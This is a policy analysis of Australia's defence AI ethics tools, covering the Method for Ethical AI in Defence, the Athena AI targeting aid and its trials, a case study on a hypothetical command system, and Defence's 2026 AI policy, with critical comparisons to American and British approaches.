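In this model, a machine's integrity is only that of the people who make and use it. Buyers can test whether a drone finds its target, but those tests can't reveal whether a supplier has hidden a flaw or left a back door in the code. This is presumably why supply chains and reliance on foreign suppliers appear under trust, next to safety and testing.

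Good data doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. The ship's computer had recorded a civilian signal, and another American ship confirmed that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew remembered a military signal and reported a descent. Devitt and colleagues suggest that AI could have presented the civilian explanation to the captain, though they concede that he might not have had time to consider it.

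### Australia's nine-stage system of control

In discussing governance, Devitt and colleagues draw on a paper that Australia submitted to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2019. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists the paper as "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems".

The system has nine stages:

1. Legal and policy framework
2. Design and development
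3. Testing, evaluation and review
4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Pre-deployment selection
6. Weapon use parameters
7. Pre-deployment certification and training
8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. After-action evaluation

The idea is that people control a weapon throughout its life, not only when someone pulls the trigger. General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, said that human discretion mattered at some point, but the point would vary. On this view, a ship's defences could shoot down a missile faster than any sailor could react and still be under human control, because people had tested the system, limited its use and decided to switch it on.

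This account is more realistic than one that covers only the last few seconds before an attack, but a list of stages does not settle how much control is enough. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) discusses whether the system could connect broad principles to engineering practice, and what legal standard such a structure should include that performance tests could measure. The 2021 report names the stages but does not set standards for them or explain when a system that keeps learning after the third stage should have another review.

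The system also had a diplomatic purpose. Devitt and Copeland (2021) record in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that Australia called a sweeping ban on autonomous weapons premature and used the system to argue that existing law was sufficient. In 2015, a Senate committee had not been convinced that the existing law of war and arms control agreements should be the only rules, and had suggested that a separate regime might be necessary.

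### The checklist, the risk matrix and the LEAPP

The workshop organisers developed three tools to turn the facets into project paperwork. All three were still under internal review when Defence released the report, so iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* wrote that projects "could soon" have to use the checklist.

The checklist has six steps. A project team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how the AI will work with its operators and resist misuse, and which ethical frameworks the team will use. The team then employs suitable experts and tests the system with appropriate methods. The steps are sensible, but a team can complete all of them and still build something it shouldn't, because the checklist doesn't treat any answer as a failure.

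The Ethical AI Risk Matrix goes into more detail. It is a table with one row for each activity and eight columns. Here is a row for an invented project, software that labels vehicles in drone footage:

| Column | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Train and test the vehicle detector |
| Ethical issue | Governance (confidence): the detector may label an ambulance "truck" with high confidence |
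| Risk | High |
| Actions | Add ambulances to the training images; add an "unknown" label; test on 500 vehicles of unfamiliar types |
| Timeline | January to June |
| Outcome | The detector marks at least 95% of the unfamiliar vehicles "unknown" |
| Assignee | Lead test engineer |
| Status | Images collected; testing not started |

A row like this helps by turning a vague worry into a test and making someone answerable for running it. But the project team chose the 95% target itself, and the matrix includes nothing about whether that is high enough or what should happen if the detector reaches only 90%.

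A bigger problem is that, under the instructions, the risk column is for the risk "to the project objectives" if the team ignores the issue, so a danger to civilians counts only insofar as it endangers the project. In the report's sample row, which covers unjust bias in an algorithm, the benefit listed for removing the bias is a lower risk to the project, for example through more "stakeholder buy-in". A careful team would write down the danger to people anyway, but the form does not require it.

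The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), is for larger projects whose ethical risk exceeds "a certain threshold", which the report does not define. It is a draft contract document that sets out what a supplier's plan should contain. The supplier would explain how it will answer the five facet questions, prevent misuse, supervise subcontractors, and test legal and ethical requirements alongside technical ones. Defence could use the plan to follow the supplier's progress and prepare for an Article 36 review.

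If written into contracts, the LEAPP could have had more force than the other tools, because a supplier who ignores a contract can lose money. In 2021, though, it was only an example of a possible plan, and Defence had not approved it for official use. Devitt and colleagues intended to send it to Defence and industry for comment before anyone considered it for contracts. The draft refers suppliers to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with "XXXX" where the document number should be. Devitt and Copeland later confirmed that no such framework existed.

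### How much the workshop can support

"A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" describes its data as "patchy". Nearly half the attendees never used the platform, and the figures exclude the speakers. The evidence that people attached ranged from peer-reviewed papers to blog posts and Wikipedia articles. Devitt and colleagues recommend more workshops and warn against treating the topics as complete.

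The organisers also influenced what people voted on. Before the event they posted their own hypotheses, including some adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a guide from the engineers' association IEEE. They later used the same guide to help consolidate the facets. Any agreement between the workshop and the IEEE is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Early hypotheses also had longer to collect the twelve contributors they needed. The organisers posted first to show people that rough or controversial ideas were welcome, which was a fair reason, and participants could still vote the organisers' hypotheses down.

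Scholz also had a stake in the report's contents, because his proposal for weapons that abort unlawful attacks appears under the law facet, with his 2018 paper cited in support.

Devitt had a commercial interest in BetterBeliefs. She had helped to design it at Queensland University of Technology and was chief executive of the company that held the licence to it. She was also a lead planner of the workshop and the first author of the report. She declared her interest to her employer and to the participants, DSTG approved the arrangement, and the company provided the platform free as a trial. She also agreed to stay out of any commercial discussions about the platform while working for DSTG.

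These were proper precautions, and it is hard to see how owning the platform would have led her to prefer one ethical topic to another. Her ownership matters more for the report's claim that this way of working gives "more defensible results". She was the report's lead author and stood to gain if readers believed that claim, and they can't check the scoring because the statistical methods are not public.

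### Comparisons with American and British approaches

The defence researcher Zoe Stanley-Lockman, whom Devitt and Copeland quote, called the Method "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies", even if it was only an opinion.

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, were more critical. They compared the report with two American guides, the only other methods of this kind they knew of that a defence organisation had published. The US Department of Defense's 2022 implementation pathway assigns tasks to named offices and estimates when each task will be finished. The other guide, from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military, provides questions and worksheets for planning, development and deployment.

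In their view, all three guides leave the hardest judgements to the people using them. The American pathway gives no specific help when two principles conflict. The Defense Innovation Unit asks whether a team has "clearly defined tasks" without explaining what counts as clear. The Australian Method does not show how to get from a facet to a specific ethical requirement, or describe the wider process that would make its results reliable and repeatable.

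The vehicle-detector row above shows this. Someone had to work out that "confidence" meant testing on unfamiliar vehicles, because the Method does not specify this. A second team could have read the same topic and only added a percentage to the screen. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), who were the first to apply the Method formally, also asked in *Case Study* for a closer link between the facets and the tools.

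The Method also doesn't rank values that conflict. A detector that explains each decision may be slower than one that doesn't, and the delay may get soldiers killed. Devitt and colleagues recognise such conflicts and call for more work on how to balance the values involved. They had rejected fixed principles partly because principles contradict one another, but the answers to questions about transparency and effectiveness can conflict just as easily.

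Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own AI ethics principles in 2022. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) uses them to illustrate a different method, one that relies on an independent ethics board. The board would include experts, technology suppliers and people from defence, civil society and organisations such as the Red Cross. It would divide an AI system's life into stages, work out what each principle requires at each stage, and set criteria for balancing principles that conflict in a particular case.

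Taddeo and colleagues want the board to be independent so that developers can't choose the reading of a principle that suits them, and so that institutions can't push hard moral decisions onto employees who lack the training. An independent board would deal with the main weakness of the risk matrix, which is that the project team sets its own targets. But it would be slower and more expensive than a checklist, and it would need access to classified designs and the power to delay a contract.

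## What happened when the ethics tools were used

Two uses of the centre's ethics tools are publicly documented in detail. In one, a company developed Athena AI, a targeting aid that warns soldiers when they are not allowed to attack a person or object. In the other, a government official used the Method to look for ethical risks in a command system that nobody had built. People who had helped write the Method took part in both.

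### How the team built Athena AI

Athena AI came out of Cyborg Dynamics Engineering, one of the two companies that tested surrender detection for the centre. Its founder, Stephen Bornstein, is an engineer and an army reserve officer. The software searches video for civilians, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts an operator when it finds them. Unlike MinAI, which would make the weapon itself abort, Athena only warns the operator, who can still attack after missing or rejecting the warning.

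*A Case Study on Developing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car driving through a town. Before attacking it, a soldier has to consider where the weapon will land, what it will do to the car, and which people and buildings are nearby, all of which change as the car moves.

The team began with scenarios written by a former ADF legal officer, each involving a difficult decision based on limited information. Academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. The scenarios determined what the first screens would show and which rules the software had to follow.

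In 2019 the team held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists, who study how people use machines. They discussed how AI could help soldiers follow the laws of war and their rules of engagement, and then how this could be coded. The workshops led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

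The team assessed the training data using the Data Ethics Canvas, an Open Data Institute worksheet that prompted them to ask where the data came from, whether it was biased and what would happen if the system mislabelled something. They recorded the risks they identified in a risk matrix like the one in the 2021 report.

Suppose the software confused a wounded soldier lying on the ground with one lying down to shoot. The team would identify the danger with the worksheet, and might use the matrix to assign an engineer to collect more footage of both. At the next project milestone, the team would decide whether the risk was under control, had disappeared because of a design change, or needed more monitoring.

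This is a sensible process, and it began early enough to affect the design. Roberson and colleagues report additions to the AI's training, and the operator can see the estimated blast damage and the AI's confidence. But they do not trace any risk from discovery to solution, or describe a feature that the engineers dropped on ethical grounds, so the case study is weak evidence that embedded ethicists change what engineers build.

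It is also a poor test of the Method. Four of the six authors, including Scholz and Devitt, worked for the centre. The other two were Bornstein and Liivoja, whose university programme the centre funded. Some of the project's working methods became tools in the 2021 report, so the Method partly describes what the Athena team was already doing.

### Does Athena AI improve decisions?

Roberson and colleagues left testing for later. Bornstein described one trial in an interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, published after an American company bought Athena in 2025. DSTG had assessed Athena in an exercise with joint terminal attack controllers, the soldiers who direct air strikes from the front. Civilians and other protected people kept changing roles during the exercise. Bornstein said Athena led to faster and more lawful decisions, but he gave no figures.

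In a fact sheet for buyers, Athena AI (2023) also listed independent reviews by DSTG's human factors group and Deakin University. Neither review appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many protected people Athena misses, how often it raises false alarms, or how much better controllers do with it.

Athena's legal compliance is equally hard to check. Bornstein told Inside Unmanned Systems that work with the centre, DSTG and the consultancy International Weapons Review helped Athena comply with "standards like Article 36 of the Geneva Convention". But Article 36 requires states to review weapons and isn't a product standard, so a company can only supply evidence for the state's review.

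The best public evidence on tools of this kind comes from UNSW Canberra. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports army-funded experiments with 81 trainee officers. Each trainee played a remote gunner protecting colleagues and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips carried text labels, some of them wrong. The labels imitated Athena's, according to *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues).

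The labels made no statistically significant difference. In one comparison using clear footage, trainees made the right decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers then blurred the footage for a second group, expecting it to need more help. That group did best with the wrong labels, at 72.2%, but this difference was not significant either.

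One of the cameras had an unusual shape, and trainees seem to have mistaken it for a weapon. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model of the clear clips gives a 94% chance of a correct decision if he held a rifle, but 32% if he held the camera. By that estimate, about two in three trainees would have shot him when he held the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that trainees hesitated to fire, but these estimates suggest the opposite. Athena is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake, but correct labels had no significant effect in these clips.

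The experiment is still a weak test of Athena, because the researchers added the labels themselves. The task was to tell weapons from cameras and phones, which is different from noticing a surrender or a red cross. Wrong labels were as common as right ones across the full set of clips, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. It is reasonable to ignore a tool that is wrong half the time. People might pay more attention to an accurate one, or come to trust it too much.

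Even so, the result matters to the choice between Athena and MinAI, because a warning does not protect anyone if operators ignore it. But an operator might recognise a false alarm that would make MinAI cancel a lawful strike. Bornstein has said that Athena makes a "wave-off" possible if a civilian enters the strike radius, which sounds closer to MinAI, but he did not say whether the software or a person would call off the attack.

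### Who bought Athena AI

Athena AI made sales to Defence despite the lack of published accuracy figures. Stoago's *What does ATHENA ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE PTY LTD do for the Australian Government?*, an online tally of government contracts, lists 18 with Defence since 2021, worth $11.9 million. More than half of the money came in 2022. The company's 2023 fact sheet lists Army Headquarters, the army's combat engineers and DSTG's weapons division among its customers.

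American firms were interested too. Athena licensed its software for the Teal 2, a military drone, to detect people and weapons at night, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Red Cat Partners with Athena AI for Artificial intelligence, Computer Vision*. Dougherty's *Athena AI signs trio of purchase orders with US DOD suppliers* reported three orders from companies that supply the American military.

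The Oregon company SightLine Applications bought Athena in March 2025 (Unmanned Systems Technology, *SightLine Acquires AI-Enabled Computer Vision Specialist*, 2025). The companies did not disclose the price, and Bornstein became SightLine's chief product officer (Business News Australia, *SightLine Applications in strategic US defence play by acquiring Brisbane's Athena AI*). Artemis, the private equity firm that owned SightLine, sold it to Acron Technologies in April 2026 (Artemis, 2026).

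By then the main product had a different emphasis. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Launches with Software for SOCOM* (2025) describes "Aided Target Recognition", which detects, classifies and tracks objects for American special forces and the US Army. The 2022 case study had presented Athena as a way to recognise what soldiers may not attack. Both uses need much the same technology, because software that tells civilians from fighters can also help soldiers find the fighters. It is unclear whether the new owners still review the 70-page framework every six months.

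The sale also fits poorly with the Method, which lists dependence on foreign suppliers among its ethical topics. If the ADF still uses Athena, it relies on a foreign-owned company to update a tool developed partly with Australian public money.

### Testing the Method on an imaginary command system

The first formal application of the Method was the 2022 DSTG report by Gaetjens and colleagues. Dianna Gaetjens was on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the project had the equivalent of one full-time worker. Her secondment ran from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021, although the report elsewhere gives the time available as about eight weeks. The secondment ended two days before Defence publicly released the Method. Devitt co-authored both the report and the Method.

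The study drew on Allied IMPACT, a research system developed by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. One uncrewed vehicle usually needs a team of about four people. Gaetjens and colleagues report that Allied IMPACT let a single operator manage 17 vehicles during the exercise Autonomous Warrior in 2018, though Scholz put the number at 13.

The operator chooses a "play", a term from American football, such as "search an area". The software then proposes a vehicle and a plan, and a module called COMPACT checks the plan against policies such as airspace rules. If the operator wants to fire a weapon, another module, the Authority Pathway, leads the operator through nine steps based on the law of armed conflict.

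Allied IMPACT was only a demonstration, so Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a successor that soldiers could use in the field. It would monitor the operator's voice and eye movements for signs of overload, and could then take over tasks or show less information. This might improve the operator's performance, but if the system leaves out a fact that turns out to be vital, it may be unfair to hold the operator responsible for the decision.

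To find such problems, they studied the system's documents, interviewed DSTG experts and watched a demonstration. They then went through all 20 of the Method's topics and wrote seven scenarios about the most serious risks.

In the first scenario, a drone on a routine flight detects suspicious activity in a building of strategic importance, and command orders troops to clear it. A ground robot goes inside and encounters nobody, but it finds toys and children's books, so the system classifies the occupants as probably children.

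Friendly soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters, though they aren't certain. They have glimpsed adult-sized people inside, and there were earlier reports of gunfire. A car with child seats is parked outside, but it looks old and unused, and someone may have put it there as a trick.

Command has little experience with such systems, and this one gives no confidence rating. Command assumes the system is right and chooses non-lethal force, so the operator uses the Authority Pathway to release tear gas from another robot. The people who run out are enemy fighters, and they attack the soldiers, causing casualties.

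Gaetjens and colleagues ask how command should compare a machine's assessment with a soldier's, and what other information the system could have given the operator. A confidence rating might have helped, but it was more important for command to know that the system had inferred children from toys without seeing anyone, which a percentage alone would not reveal. The casualties don't prove that the decision was wrong, since the same caution would have looked wise if there had been children inside.

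The scenario's list of key issues also omits a legal problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds Australia, forbids the use of tear gas as a method of warfare, and using it to drive suspected fighters out of a building during a conflict would probably count. Yet the operator releases the gas through a module that is supposed to enforce the law of armed conflict. The Method's law facet would not have helped much, because it covers only de-escalation, protected symbols and surrender, though Gaetjens and colleagues suggest broadening it.

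The other scenarios cover different risks. In one, a cyberattack leaves a single operator trying to control 30 vehicles by hand, which would take about 120 people. In another, software that estimates mental strain from people's voices was trained mostly on white men who are native English speakers. It wrongly rates women and ethnic minorities as less able to cope, so they lose the chance to become operators. The scenarios might be useful in training, but Gaetjens and colleagues did not test them.

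### The gaps the study found

Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence write an accountability framework covering which decisions a machine may make alone and who is responsible for them. The framework should also say how much a person must know about a machine's recommendation before it is fair to blame them for accepting it. They wanted better training for operators, commanders and developers, and common rules for collecting, storing and using the data behind AI. They had not had time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, so they only suspected that these gaps existed.

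They had firmer grounds for their criticisms of the Method because they had used it. Working through 20 topics takes a long time, and some will hardly matter for a given system. They proposed a quick first rating of each topic, from 1 for little or no risk to 3 for a risk that developers must deal with before anyone uses the system. They also asked for worked examples and a glossary. In the Method, for instance, "accountability" mainly means keeping records, while most readers would expect it to mean answering for a decision. They suggested new topics too, including data and people's ability to challenge a decision.

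They called the Method "comprehensive and effective" overall. It helped one official quickly list many different problems. But they did not compare it with another method, or with what a lawyer and an engineer might have found without it. And because the system was imaginary, nobody could check whether the analysis would have made it safer.

### Defence's policy in 2026

The centre also produced guidance for a wider audience, including the Responsible AI for Defence toolkit, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Gateway, and a code of practice for autonomous and remotely operated vessels. These guides need updating as laws and software change, and the centre no longer has its federal grant.

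The Australian Department of Defence separately released its own AI policy in March 2026, as Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported. *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) applies to the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency, from the first research on an AI system to its disposal.

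The policy requires Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The principles are that AI should be accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed to limit bias and unintended harm.

The most concrete rule requires every AI system to have an Accountable Officer, a named official who answers for it at its current stage. When a system moves from purchase into service, for example, the outgoing officer must explain its risks and limits before a new officer takes over, and Defence must document the transfer. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

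The policy does not mention the Method or the LEAPP, and its list of related documents includes nothing from the centre. The Australian Department of Defence's *Artificial intelligence* web page lists the policy as its only resource. Defence has therefore not adopted the Method in its published policy. The Method was never official, so Defence had no need to repeal it. But the policy resembles the centre's ethics work in several places.

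| Subject | The centre's work and the 2022 DSTG study | The 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The DSTG study calls for an accountability framework | An Accountable Officer answers for each system |
| Legal review | The Athena case study wants Article 36 reviews to begin during design | Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible |
| Records | The Method has a facet on traceability | Officers must document risks, limits and transfers of accountability |
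| Training | The Method and the DSTG study call for better education | Users must have training that matches the risk |

These similarities do not show that the centre influenced the policy. The Australian Department of Defence names other sources for its principles, Australia's 2019 AI ethics framework and the government's 2024 policy on AI. The Method had compared its results with the same 2019 framework, so some overlap was likely. Early legal advice also follows from Article 36, which already covers the study and development of weapons. People who knew the Method may have helped write the policy, but there is no public evidence that they did.

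A Defence contract that required a LEAPP would be much stronger evidence. One could exist without outsiders knowing, because Defence does not normally publish its contracts in full. The documented influence is mostly on people close to the centre, such as the Athena team, though researchers elsewhere still refer to the Method. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite it in 2026 as an example framework for responsible military AI.

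The policy establishes who is accountable for a system, which was one of the questions from the 2022 study. It does not specify how much that person, or a commander using the system, must understand. In the scenario with the toys, the Accountable Officer would have had to document the missing confidence rating as a limitation, but the policy does not set a minimum standard for the information a system must provide to command.

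Project teams will therefore need more detailed procedures. The policy gives the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, a separate body inside Defence, the job of developing ways to check compliance. That body could use the Method's risk matrix or the LEAPP, or write something new.
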